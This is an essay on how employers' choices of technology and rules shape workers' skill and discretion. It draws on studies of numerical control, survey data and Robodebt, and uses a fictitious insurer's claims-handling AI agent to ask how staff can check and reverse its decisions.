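The economist Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy, direct control, for the only one. Under direct control, managers supervise closely, give each worker as little responsibility as possible and threaten those who fall short. Under responsible autonomy, managers let workers organise much of their own work and try to win their loyalty, hoping workers will use this freedom in the firm's interest. Thompson (2018), in *Evaluation of deskilling thesis*, gives teachers as an example of responsible autonomy, since they differ in how they teach, mark and give feedback.

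Friedman expected responsible autonomy to benefit firms that depend on workers they cannot easily replace, either because their skills are scarce or they are organised well enough to disrupt production. It also suits work that changes in ways managers cannot foresee. The firm usually has to offer some job security in return, which makes it harder to cut staff later. Direct control is cheaper when workers are easy to replace. One firm may use both strategies. For example, an insurer might let its few experts on factory fires set the agent's rules but give its call-centre staff a script.

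Edwards, whose work also informed the six mechanisms of algorithmic control, distinguished three systems of control in *Contested Terrain* (1979). Under simple control, a boss gives orders in person and rewards or punishes workers at will. Under technical control, machinery sets the pace and order of the work, as on an assembly line. Under bureaucratic control, managers rely on written rules, job grades and promotion ladders. Edwards thought that firms moved from one system to another partly because workers found ways to fight each of them. The assembly line, for example, allowed a small group to stop a whole plant, as American car workers did in the sit-down strikes of the 1930s.

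An employer can combine technical and bureaucratic control in an AI agent. At the fictitious insurer, the software might select which claims a handler sees, while company policy limits which of them she may reopen. Winning a broader right to reopen claims would not help her much if the software never showed her the doubtful ones.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy wanted to know why workers worked as hard as they did. In the mid-1970s, he spent ten months operating machines in a shop near Chicago where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in the 1940s. His book *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes how the operators treated the piece-rate system as a game they called "making out". They tried to produce enough to earn a bonus, but not so much that managers would raise the target. The game made the day pass faster and earned good players respect. Burawoy concluded that it also produced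 the workers' consent, because they had to accept its rules to play and put their ingenuity into beating the targets rather than asking why the firm had set them.

So workers can have discretion and still not use it to check the agent's decisions. Suppose the insurer ranks its handlers by the number of cases they close each day. Even if no manager tells them to stop checking, they may compete to clear the agent's queue, take pride in doing it well, and let through refusals they would have questioned without the ranking.

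### The machine that learned from a machinist

Braverman used numerically controlled machine tools as an example of how planning moved into the office. Noble (1979) traced their history in *Social choice in machine design* and found that engineers had first built a machine that left the planning to the machinist.

A factory can build a machine to make millions of copies of one car part, but machine tools have to cut many different parts in small batches. To automate them, engineers needed a medium such as tape to carry the instructions and a way to get the instructions onto it. The second problem was much harder. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms solved it with a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine repeated them when the tape was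 played. The system could reproduce a machinist's work many times, but a firm still needed a machinist to make the first one of each new part.

Numerical control started from the engineer's drawing instead. Programmers described the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, and broke the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and subcontracted most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT engineers knew little about cutting metal and soon discovered how hard it was to put a machinist's skill into code.

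The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker invested its own money, so the air force created a market by paying for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. It also pushed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that could handle almost any shape but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Aircraft companies could afford these because the air force was paying, but most small shops could not. British firms started four similar projects in the mid-1950s and gave up when the expected market failed to appear (Hamilton, 1997). This fits Noble's argument that the American machines did not succeed on price.

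Record-playback, meanwhile, disappeared. Gisholt's system was shelved after a leading maker of numerical controls bought the company, and GE stopped mentioning the feature in its manuals, though its equipment still had it. Noble interviewed engineers who had worked on both technologies. One potential customer at a demonstration had asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE consulting engineer told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds, cuts and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" GE had also just had the biggest strike in its history, led by machinists, and it kept the automation project secret.

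### Was it control or cost?

Noble's own account contains much of the economic argument against his view. The air force wanted complex parts cut along four or five axes, often from difficult materials, and record-playback could not make them. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guided older machines, and on the wages of the people who made them. The air force was paying for this work, which gave manufacturers an obvious reason to pursue it.

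Employers can want more control as a way to lower costs. Researchers for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited seven small metalworking shops in New England. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* reports that owners bought numerically controlled machines partly to gain better control over the shop. The machines were predictable, so owners could estimate more accurately what a job would cost before bidding for it and when they could deliver it. An owner might want these benefits even if he didn't care whether his machinists were obedient.

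Noble answers that companies on cost-plus contracts, which reimbursed their costs and added a profit, had little reason to choose the cheapest method, and that firms rarely checked afterward whether a machine had paid for itself. He also objects to treating control as just another way to make a profit, because an accountant looking only at savings cannot tell a machine that raises output from one that breaks workers' resistance.

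Several people told Noble plainly that managers wanted control, so his interviews are good evidence of that motive, though weaker evidence that it was decisive. The need for five-axis cutting could explain the aircraft industry's choice on its own. It doesn't explain why shops that made simpler parts were never able to buy record-playback, which Noble says was at least as reliable and could work to the same thousandth of an inch. Subsidy and managers' dislike of depending on machinists could both plausibly explain this, and Noble's evidence isn't enough to separate the two.

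Managers did not get all the control they had wanted from the machines. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood metal had to stand by and make corrections. Many firms that first put unskilled people on the machines soon changed their minds. Operators also had a dial for overriding the feed rate, the speed at which the tool moves through the metal. They used it both to correct problems and to slow the work down, and in some shops they set every dial to 70% or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%, and others locked the dials. Locking them caused serious trouble because the shops could not make good parts without the operators' corrections.

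Employees who are given an override to catch errors may also use it for their own purposes. If the insurer's handlers reversed refusals just to get angry customers off the phone, managers might be tempted to remove the override altogether, which would also stop handlers from correcting real errors.

### The same machines in different hands

By the late 1970s, machine tools had small computers that let people edit programs on the shop floor. Noble compared two factories that used the same types of these machines, employed roughly the same number of people and made similar products, including aircraft parts.

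At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when the programmers were at home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited the programs. They changed the order of the cuts and sometimes the whole structure of a program, and a programmer then approved the corrected version for the permanent library. Noble asked one programmer whether he minded the operators tampering with his work, and the programmer replied that "the operator knows best".

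In 1971 the Norwegian metalworkers' union hired a government computing centre to study the new technology without the employers' involvement. It then won agreements that gave it a say in decisions about new systems. At Kongsberg, a "data shop steward" examined each system that managers proposed, and the union assigned another man to make sure the steward did not become too much of a technician.

The comparison shows that the machines could be used under either arrangement, but two factories cannot show that bargaining made the difference. Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway: the state owned the factory, the town was a close working-class community, and the law encouraged workers to take part in decisions. Noble also gives no figures for output or faulty parts at either plant.

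Managers sometimes tried giving operators more control over their work and then abandoned it. Noble describes an American plant where operators worked without foremen, scheduled their own parts and got some training in programming. Morale improved and the share of scrapped parts fell, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. It said expanding the scheme would have meant paying a bonus to too many people. The union's business agent, one of the scheme's strongest supporters, said the company was losing control of the workforce.

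Kelley (1989) used survey data in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* and found that office staff and shop-floor workers shared control of programming in American plants, which fitted neither Taylor's model nor its opposite. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (Kelley, 1990) used a 1986–87 survey of production managers at a random sample of factories in 21 industries. It found that the technology and the product market did not by themselves determine whether shop-floor workers could take on programming. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to offer workers the most opportunity to do so, whatever the plants' technical and economic conditions.

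This evidence that machinery does not determine who decides is much stronger than the evidence from two factories. It gives less support to the idea that bargaining does, since small shops often have no union, and none of the seven that OTA visited had one. A more likely explanation is that a firm with a dozen employees has no programming department to keep the work for itself.

People disagreed about how typical Noble's aircraft plants were. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that most of the machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist still planned the cuts. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment in 1983, but he agreed that the smallest shops' share was growing. The small-shop owners OTA interviewed,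 however, had mostly moved planning away from the shop floor, although operators did some programming in at least one shop and some editing in at least one.

### Rules that help and rules that police

Choices about technology also include the rules a firm writes for using it. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) tried to explain why employees hate some written procedures and welcome others. They distinguished coercive procedures, which managers design to force effort and compliance, from enabling procedures, which help people do their work well and cope when something goes wrong.

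They took the distinction from the design of machines. In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people walked away from a paper jam rather than try to clear it. Xerox redesigned the machine so that users could see how it worked and fix simple faults themselves, rather than keep trying to build a copier that never needed human help or train specialist operators. This made jams much less of a nuisance, even if they were just as frequent.

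Adler and Borys identified four features that separate the two types. Each of them suggests a question to ask about an AI agent.

| Feature | Coercive example | Enabling example | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: users can fix breakdowns themselves | Shops lock the control panel, so operators must call a technician | Car workers revise a work method that fails | Can an employee who finds an error correct it and get the cause fixed? |
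| Internal transparency: users can see how the process works and why | Staff get a list of duties without reasons | The manual explains its rules and includes the best past example | Can she see the evidence and the rule behind a decision? |
| Global transparency: users can see the wider system | Operators see data for their own machine only | Operators can call up data for any station on the line | Can she see how the agent treats similar cases, and what happens after it decides? |
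| Flexibility: users can depart from the standard process | Only a supervisor can approve skipping a step | Engineers choose among four approved processes | Can she take a case away from the agent without asking permission? |

A firm can do well on one question and badly on another. The insurer's handlers can see every decision in a log, which gives them some global transparency. If the log records only "refused" and an amount, they have no internal transparency and cannot tell whether the agent misread the policy. A handler who can reverse a single refusal but cannot correct the agent has only half of what repair requires, because the agent will make the same mistake on the next burst-pipe claim.

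The engineers in the table's last row show why flexibility can improve a firm's information. Under time pressure, they had been secretly skipping steps in a procedure for changing product designs. A task force found some steps were safe to skip in certain cases, so it wrote four versions of the procedure and explained when to use each. Until then, managers reading the official records would have believed that everyone followed every step. Employees who secretly work around an AI agent leave equally misleading records.

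Managers can misuse even a well-designed system. One company that Adler and Borys studied built a tracking system to make design changes easier to follow. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their engineers and disparage rival departments, until a senior manager insisted that the procedures were "tools, not weapons". Similarly, if a log lets handlers compare the agent's decisions, a supervisor can also use it to count how often each handler disagrees with the agent.

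Adler and Borys thought coercive rules were the more likely outcome. Managers usually have more power than their staff, and they can push blame down the hierarchy more easily than staff can push it up. Firms without demanding customers or competitors also have less reason to learn from mistakes. But automation makes the remaining problems harder to predict and stoppages more expensive, so firms gain more from employees who can respond. Adler and Borys thought unions, works councils and other forms of employee voice were probably necessary to narrow the gap in power, but not sufficient.

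Their article presents a theory with illustrations but does not test it. Adler later argued in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* that the two types were too neatly separated, because employees typically experience a bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at once. Bruegel's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a review that predates today's agents, gives the original distinction some support. It found that algorithmic management tended to harm jobs more when firms used it to prescribe work than when they used it to support workers. The review did not examine how many errors people caught.

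An employer has more freedom over its rules than over its machines. Adler and Borys point out that suppliers design equipment for many customers, whereas firms usually develop their own procedures. An insurer that buys an agent probably cannot retrain the underlying model, but it can write the agent's instructions, decide who may change them and give handlers time to read the log. If the vendor supplies no usable log, the insurer would have to buy a different product to give handlers one.

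### Where the same agent should give different results

This theory predicts that firms using the same agent will end up with different levels of oversight, and that these differences will depend on the cost of errors, the cost of labour and the bargaining power of employees. Critics can fairly ask for a specific prediction like this, because the theory holds that outcomes vary with circumstances.

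To see how the two costs matter, suppose that letting handlers reopen claims takes 200 hours of their time a month, at $30 an hour, and stops 30 wrong decisions.

Cost of checking: 200 × $30 = $6,000

Break-even cost of an error: $6,000 ÷ 30 = $200

An insurer that loses $500 on each error, perhaps because customers complain to a regulator and win, avoids $15,000 of losses and should keep the handlers checking. An insurer whose customers rarely complain may lose only $50 on each error, so it avoids $1,500 and has a reason to stop. If handlers cost $90 an hour, checking would cost $18,000 and even the first insurer would lose money on it. Neither insurer's calculation includes the customers' own losses from wrong refusals.

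Braverman could accept all of this, because he also expected employers to follow costs. The more distinctive prediction is that the second insurer will keep some unprofitable checks if its employees are strong enough to insist on them. This part of the view would be wrong if researchers compared firms with the same agent and similar costs, and found that employees had the same power to intervene regardless of their bargaining strength. Given Kelley's evidence on small plants, such a study would also have to account for firm size.

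The outcome also depends on what employees bargain for. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* cites research suggesting that a strong labour movement can reduce the inequality in jobs and pay that technological change causes. According to OTA, American unions generally tried to ease workers' adjustment to new technology, whereas the Norwegian metalworkers also demanded information about the systems and a say in choosing them. A union at the insurer could win generous redundancy terms for the handlers without securing anyone the time to read the agent's log.

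## Do skill and discretion rise and fall together?

Braverman expected most workers to lose skill and discretion together, Zuboff hoped they would gain both, and De Witte and Steijn expected skill to rise while discretion fell. Researchers can test these expectations with Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has measured skill and discretion separately for decades.

### What British employees reported

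The 2024 survey was the eighth since 1986. Interviewers visited a random sample of homes in England, Wales and Scotland and interviewed 2,824 working adults face to face, 32% of the people selected. Gallie and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for unequal chances of selection and small differences in response between groups. To keep the rounds comparable, they left out a separate set of online interviews and looked only at employees aged 20 to 60.

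The measure of discretion averages each person's answers on tasks, methods, effort and quality standards, each scored from 1 to 4. An employee had "high" discretion only if the average rounded to 4, meaning "a great deal". Someone who answered "a fair amount" every time scored 3 and did not count. A fall in the share of employees with high discretion therefore doesn't mean that the rest have lost all say.

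At the fictitious insurer, a handler's survey answers would partly show whether she can slow down to read the agent's log, leave her queue to inspect a doubtful refusal, or phone the customer. The survey did not cover whether she can reverse the agent's decision.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with high task discretion | 62% (1992) | 44% (2012) | 34% |
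| Workers who would need a graduate-level qualification to get their job today | 20% (1986) | 31% (2006) | 46% |
| Workers whose training for their type of work lasted over six months | 32% (1986) | 41% (2006) | 33% |

Discretion fell by 28 percentage points in 32 years, while the demand for graduates more than doubled. The 1992 figure for discretion comes from WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*, a summary by Alan Felstead, one of the survey's directors.

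Skill may not have risen as clearly as the graduate figures suggest. The share of jobs needing long training has fallen since 2006, and Davies and colleagues found that in every round since 1997, about half of workers have needed six months or more to learn their jobs well. The graduate measure would also rise if employers became choosier about applicants for unchanged work. Davies and colleagues point out that over-qualification fell from 39% in 2006 to about 35% in 2024, but they measured it against the same entry requirements, so choosier employers would also make it fall.

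Better evidence comes from what people do at work. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of jobs in which literacy skills were essential or very important rose from 49% to 58%. The share of workers who said they lacked opportunities to use their knowledge halved between 2001 and 2024, from 18% to 9%. But the share of workers for whom skill in dealing with clients was important fell from 49% in 2012 to 38%. On balance, jobs seem to require somewhat more knowledge than they used to, and none of these measures shows skill falling as sharply as discretion did. Whatever caused the change, De Witte and Steijn's description fits Britain better than Braverman's or the more hopeful version of Zuboff's.

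### Why skill and discretion look like one thing

In any single year, British professionals and managers are much more likely to have high discretion than sales workers or machine operatives. But between 2017 and 2024 the higher-skilled group lost discretion as well, which a comparison of jobs in 2024 alone would not show. The falls were especially marked among associate professionals, a group that includes many technicians.

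This makes the overall decline more striking, because growth in skilled jobs should have raised discretion. Suppose that 50% of people in graduate-level jobs have high discretion, compared with 30% of everyone else. The graduate-level share of jobs rose from 31% to 46% between 2006 and 2024, which by itself would have raised the overall share with high discretion from about 36% to 39%. That share actually fell, so people in similar jobs must have lost more discretion than the overall decline shows, unless many of the new graduate jobs are old jobs that now require a degree.

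Adler would object that individual autonomy is the wrong measure, since modern workers use their knowledge together. But the survey suggests that teams did not gain the discretion that individuals lost. In 2024, 62% of employees worked in teams, but the share in teams with a significant say over their tasks peaked at only 22% in 2017 and has since returned to its 2001 level. Just 7% were in teams that also had a say in managing themselves, for example by choosing members or setting targets.

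In 2024, 74% of employees said their managers organised meetings where they could express their views, more than in any earlier survey round, but only 28% said they had a great deal or quite a lot of say in decisions affecting their work. The insurer could likewise consult its handlers about the agent every month without changing anything in response.

Felstead also reports that 51% of union members thought their union had a great or fair amount of influence over how work was organised, up from 42% in 2001. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger unions bring more individual discretion, although discretion might have fallen further without them.

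### Could AI explain the decline?

AI cannot explain most of the decline in employees' discretion. Discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed level until 2012, and then started falling again. The interviewers had largely finished by the summer of 2024, before most firms could hand whole workflows to agents.

*What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues from the same research team, adds the online interviews, for a total of 4,893 workers. The share using AI software rose from 15% in the third quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second quarter of 2024. Nearly half of the best-paid tenth of workers used it, compared with 15% of workers in public services, which include health and education. Yet carers were among the groups whose discretion fell most. Interviewers did not define AI, so some people may have counted only chatbots, and a carer whose visits are scheduled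 by software might reasonably have said she didn't use AI.

The spread of computers in general doesn't fit the timing well either. The share of workers who called computers essential or very important grew by 17 points between 1997 and 2006, by 6 points between 2006 and 2017, and by another 10 points by 2024. If computers steadily took decisions away from people, discretion would have kept falling after 2001. Computers may still have reduced discretion in particular jobs, or managers may have learned only later how to use them for control.

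Brexit and the pandemic disrupted work between the last two rounds, and employers may have tightened their rules for reasons unrelated to technology. Better-educated workers may expect more say and rate the same job more harshly, which could explain some of the decline. But demand for graduates was also rising between 2001 and 2012, when reported discretion held steady.

The ten-point fall since 2012 is unlikely to be due to chance. With simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.5 points. The true margin is wider, partly because the discretion figures cover only employees, but it is probably still less than ten points. The low response rate is a bigger worry. If people with no control over their workload are less likely to agree to an interview, the survey overstates discretion, and it could also misstate the trend if this bias changed between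 rounds.

### Does the rest of Europe show the same split?

The EU agency Eurofound (2025) interviewed 36,644 workers in 35 countries in 2024. Its "skills and discretion" index for the EU rose from roughly 53 out of 100 in 2010 to 62 in 2024. The index combines training, the mental demands of the job, freedom over tasks, and a say in wider decisions, so it can rise even when workers lose influence. For example, if a skill score rises from 50 to 70 and a discretion score falls from 60 to 54, their average rises from 55 to 62.

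Eurofound found that workers had more training and more chances to use their skills, but employers consulted them less and involved them less in improving work processes, and workers were less able to apply their own ideas. It could not tell whether workers had also lost the freedom to choose the order, method and speed of their tasks, because it had changed the answer options for the questions about this.

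Albano and Curzi (2026), in *Employee Autonomy and Managerial Control*, used earlier rounds of the same survey and found that discretion rose in twelve European countries, including the United Kingdom. The share of employees who could choose or change the order of their tasks rose from 59% in 2015 to 69% in 2021 among those who used digital tools less, and from 79% to 83% among heavy users. But interviewers took yes-or-no answers in 2015, whereas for 2021 Albano and Curzi counted everyone who could do so at least "sometimes". The 2021 interviews also took place by phone during the pandemic, so the figures are weak evidence that discretion rose. The gap between heavy and light users within each year is more reliable, but it may exist because heavy users had more skilled jobs.

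Albano and Curzi describe the pattern as "controlled autonomy", in which managers set targets and check results but let employees vary their timing and methods, much as in Friedman's responsible autonomy. This might reconcile the British and European findings. An employee who can answer emails in any order but must meet a fixed quota and quality standard would report freedom in the European survey and could report little influence over effort and quality in the British one. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both sets of questions.

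Under controlled autonomy, managers also try to turn employees' solutions into standard practice. If a handler at the insurer worked out a better way to assess burst-pipe claims, specialists could write it into the agent's instructions. Her knowledge would then improve the agent's decisions, but she would no longer decide how to assess those claims.

### Who gains when software manages the work?

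In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which also covered algorithmic management, 26% of workers reported that a computer program decided some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision.

Financial services made the most use of this software, with programs allocating tasks for 34% of workers and monitoring the performance of 35%. It was also the sector where employers most often consulted employees, at 53% compared with 40% across the EU. In transport, which also used more of this software than average, the consultation figure was 35%. Employers can therefore combine the software with consultation. But the comparison doesn't show that the software is harmless, because finance employs many skilled people whom employers may have other reasons to consult.

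Managers report more algorithmic management than workers do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, introduced a survey of employers in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the answers of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The tools did not have to use AI, and software that only recorded working hours could count. A firm counted as an adopter even if the tool affected few of its staff, which helps explain why these figures are so much higher than Eurofound's.

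Of the managers who used such tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes to better information, greater speed and more autonomy. Among managers, 60% also saw a greater need for analytical skills, while 3% saw a smaller need. Skill and discretion seem to have risen together for them. The OECD did not survey their subordinates, so its survey cannot show whether the managers' extra autonomy came at the subordinates' expense.

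That autonomy may also be more limited than it seems. In the same survey, 28% of managers said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager who approves a recommendation whose logic she cannot follow may have formal authority without real authority.

Generative AI that employees use themselves may have different effects. Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* links it to less monotonous work and to workers assessing the quality of their own work more often, particularly among professionals and managers. These people may have had more interesting jobs to begin with. Still, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft and corrects it is in a very different position from a driver whose route is set by a program, and a survey that records both as working with AI would hide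 the difference.

### Knowing more and deciding less

If employees know more but may decide less, they could notice more of an agent's errors and still stop fewer of them. In the earlier example, staff stopped 10.5 of the agent's 50 wrong decisions. If better training increased the share they notice from 60% to 75%, but tighter rules cut the share of those they raise from 50% to 40% and their success rate from 70% to 55%, they would stop about 8.

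50 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.55 = 8.25 errors stopped

The staff notice 7.5 more errors but stop about two fewer. An insurer that tested its handlers only on recognising mistakes would think oversight had improved.

The British survey gives some reason to expect that employees question less when they have less say. Among employees with high influence over decisions at work, 78% had suggested an improvement in efficiency more than once in the past year, compared with 50% of those with little or no influence. The figure was 76% for employees with high task discretion and 56% for those with low task discretion. Gallie and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation, and employers may give more say to people who already speak up. The figures also cover only suggestions about efficiency, and suggesting a faster procedure is safer than telling a manager that the new software is wrong.

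Low discretion might eventually reduce skill too. Of employees with high task discretion, 43% strongly agreed that their job required them to learn new things, compared with 33% of other employees. If handlers stop learning because they can't act on what they find, the increase in how much they notice, assumed above, will not last.

### Data that would isolate the effect of AI

The British survey uses a new sample each time, so it cannot show what happened to a particular employee after her firm brought in an agent. A better study would follow the same people in firms that adopt agents at different times. For example, half the employees in both early- and late-adopting firms might start with high discretion. A year later, the share might be 40% in the firms that have adopted agents and 46% in those that have not yet.

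Estimated effect of agents: (40 − 50) − (46 − 50) = −6 percentage points

This calculation assumes that, without the agent, discretion would have changed equally in both groups. But firms that adopt early may already have been tightening control. Researchers would therefore need several years of data from before adoption or, preferably, a firm willing to choose at random which teams get the agent first.

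Such a study is becoming more practical. *AI adoption and workforce change in SMEs* (2026) reports that more than half of the small and medium-sized British firms surveyed early that year used AI, up from about a third in 2025. Most relied on generic tools, but about one in ten had bespoke systems, and those firms were roughly three times as likely to have restructured jobs. Firms with bespoke systems would therefore be a good place to study changes in who decides what.

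Researchers would also need to ask who chose the AI and what it does. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 71% of those using AI at work said they used tools their employer neither required nor prohibited, while 25% said they used required tools. Employees exercise discretion when they choose their own tools, but they may lose it if they have to accept an agent's decisions.

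*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides an index of how much language models could affect the tasks in each job. Where there is no record of adoption, researchers could use the index to check whether discretion changes more in highly exposed jobs, although employers may not have adopted AI in those jobs.

To measure oversight, researchers would also need to ask employees whether they can inspect, challenge and reverse an agent's decisions. Researchers should then match the answers with the firm's records of which decisions people challenged, which they reversed, and which later turned out to be wrong. If they measured skill separately, they could tell whether an uncorrected error went unnoticed or whether someone saw it and could not get it changed.

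## Which employees gain and lose decisions when agents do the work

Before the fictitious insurer brought in its agent, handlers settled ordinary claims themselves and took large or unusual ones to a senior specialist. Their line manager assigned the work and read a sample of files each month. The engineer who maintained the claims database had no say in how to interpret a policy.

The agent now makes the claims handlers' decisions, but someone still has to decide how it should interpret the company's policies. Suppose a policy covers a "sudden" escape of water, and a pipe drips behind a wall for a week before it bursts. Handlers used to settle such cases one at a time. Now the engineer who configures the agent either writes a rule that applies to every customer or leaves the agent to interpret "sudden".

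*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in, including the files and systems it can reach. At the insurer, an outside vendor trains the model, the engineer controls most of the rest, and the handlers control none of it. The table shows one plausible way to divide the work.

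| Role | Decided before | Can see now | Can question | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line handler | Ordinary claims | The log of decisions, and customers who complain | Single decisions, and patterns if she has time to look for them | One decision at a time |
| Senior specialist | Large and unusual claims | Claims the agent refers to him, and the instructions he advised on | How the instructions interpret the policy | Referred claims, before payment |
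| Line manager | Who handled which claim | Totals for speed, cost, complaints and reversals | The agent's overall results | Handlers' reversals, but not the agent |
| Engineer who configures the agent | Nothing about claims | The instructions and a full record of the agent's steps | Technical faults, though he may not recognise a misread policy | The whole agent, or its work on one type of claim |
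| Outside vendor | Nothing | How it trained the model, and whatever data the contract lets it see | Uses that break its terms | Every customer's access to the model |

Only the handler regularly talks to customers, but she can stop just one decision at a time. The engineer can stop thousands but may never hear from anyone whose claim the agent refused. The specialist may gain the most, but only if the insurer asks him to help write the instructions, because the agent can then apply his reading of a policy to claims he would never have seen.

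When one person makes a decision that many people used to make, a single mistake can also affect more cases and be harder to notice. Suppose ten handlers used to settle 1,000 burst-pipe claims a year. If one handler misread the policy, she could get about 100 claims wrong, and her manager might notice that her results differed from her colleagues'. If the engineer writes the same misreading into the instructions, the agent can get all 1,000 wrong, and the manager will have no other handlers' results to compare them with. But correcting the instructions once fixes every later claim.

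### From the front desk to the system designer

Public offices went through a similar change decades before AI agents. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it in two Dutch agencies, one awarding student grants and the other collecting traffic fines. It builds on Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they receive or how the state punishes them. Lipsky argued that these employees in effect make policy, because their daily decisions determine what the law means in practice.

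Dutch grant officers once had a lot of this discretion. They judged whether a student was gifted and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. Some gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head refused a student he had seen arrive by car.

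The student grant agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so it gradually wrote rules for more of what officers had judged for themselves. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the officer, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and staff who processed forms replaced the grant officers. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students could enter their own data, the agency needed fewer form processors too, and it began turning into what they call a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff mainly build, run and connect the systems.

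In such an agency, discretion belongs to the system designers, legal specialists and IT experts who turn the law into decision trees. They have to define vague terms, and each definition affects everyone the term covers. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis expected such agencies to keep only designers, managers and people who deal with the public, such as help-desk staff and the lawyers who handle objections. The insurer's handlers now have jobs much like the public-facing ones.

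The change can make decisions fairer. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. But the new traffic-fine law also removed some useful discretion. Prosecutors could previously reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis studied two agencies that had automated unusually far, so their evidence doesn't show how common the change was. They limited their argument to large organisations that handle thousands of cases under legal rules, and thought it applied best to rules with an if/then structure. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

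AI agents weaken that limit because they can apply a vague rule without anyone first turning it into a decision tree. The same shift could then reach work that older software could not do. Agents also leave designers with less control than the Dutch programmers had. If an engineer tells an agent to "pay reasonable repair costs", what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the vendor trained the model, because neither the engineer nor the handler has decided it.

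### The check that Robodebt removed

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used automated calculations to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, without a sound legal basis for the debts. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran on fixed rules rather than an AI agent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

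The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. If a person did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software could treat her as having earned $1,000 a fortnight all year.

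Actual earnings: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, and nothing while on benefits

Averaged earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight

She reported her income correctly, but the software would treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. It would then calculate a debt for benefits she was entitled to.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and contacted the people concerned. If that did not settle the matter, they required employers to give more exact pay information. They averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often when she agreed that the result matched what she had earned. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt without any of these steps, and the person had to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with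 payslips from five years earlier.

The old check also limited the size of the scheme. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken officers about 43 years at their previous rate. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

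IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Officers had protected people by getting evidence before claiming that anyone owed money. Having staff handle the cases would not have been enough without that practice. In a manual version the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied.

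### Why staff warnings did not stop it

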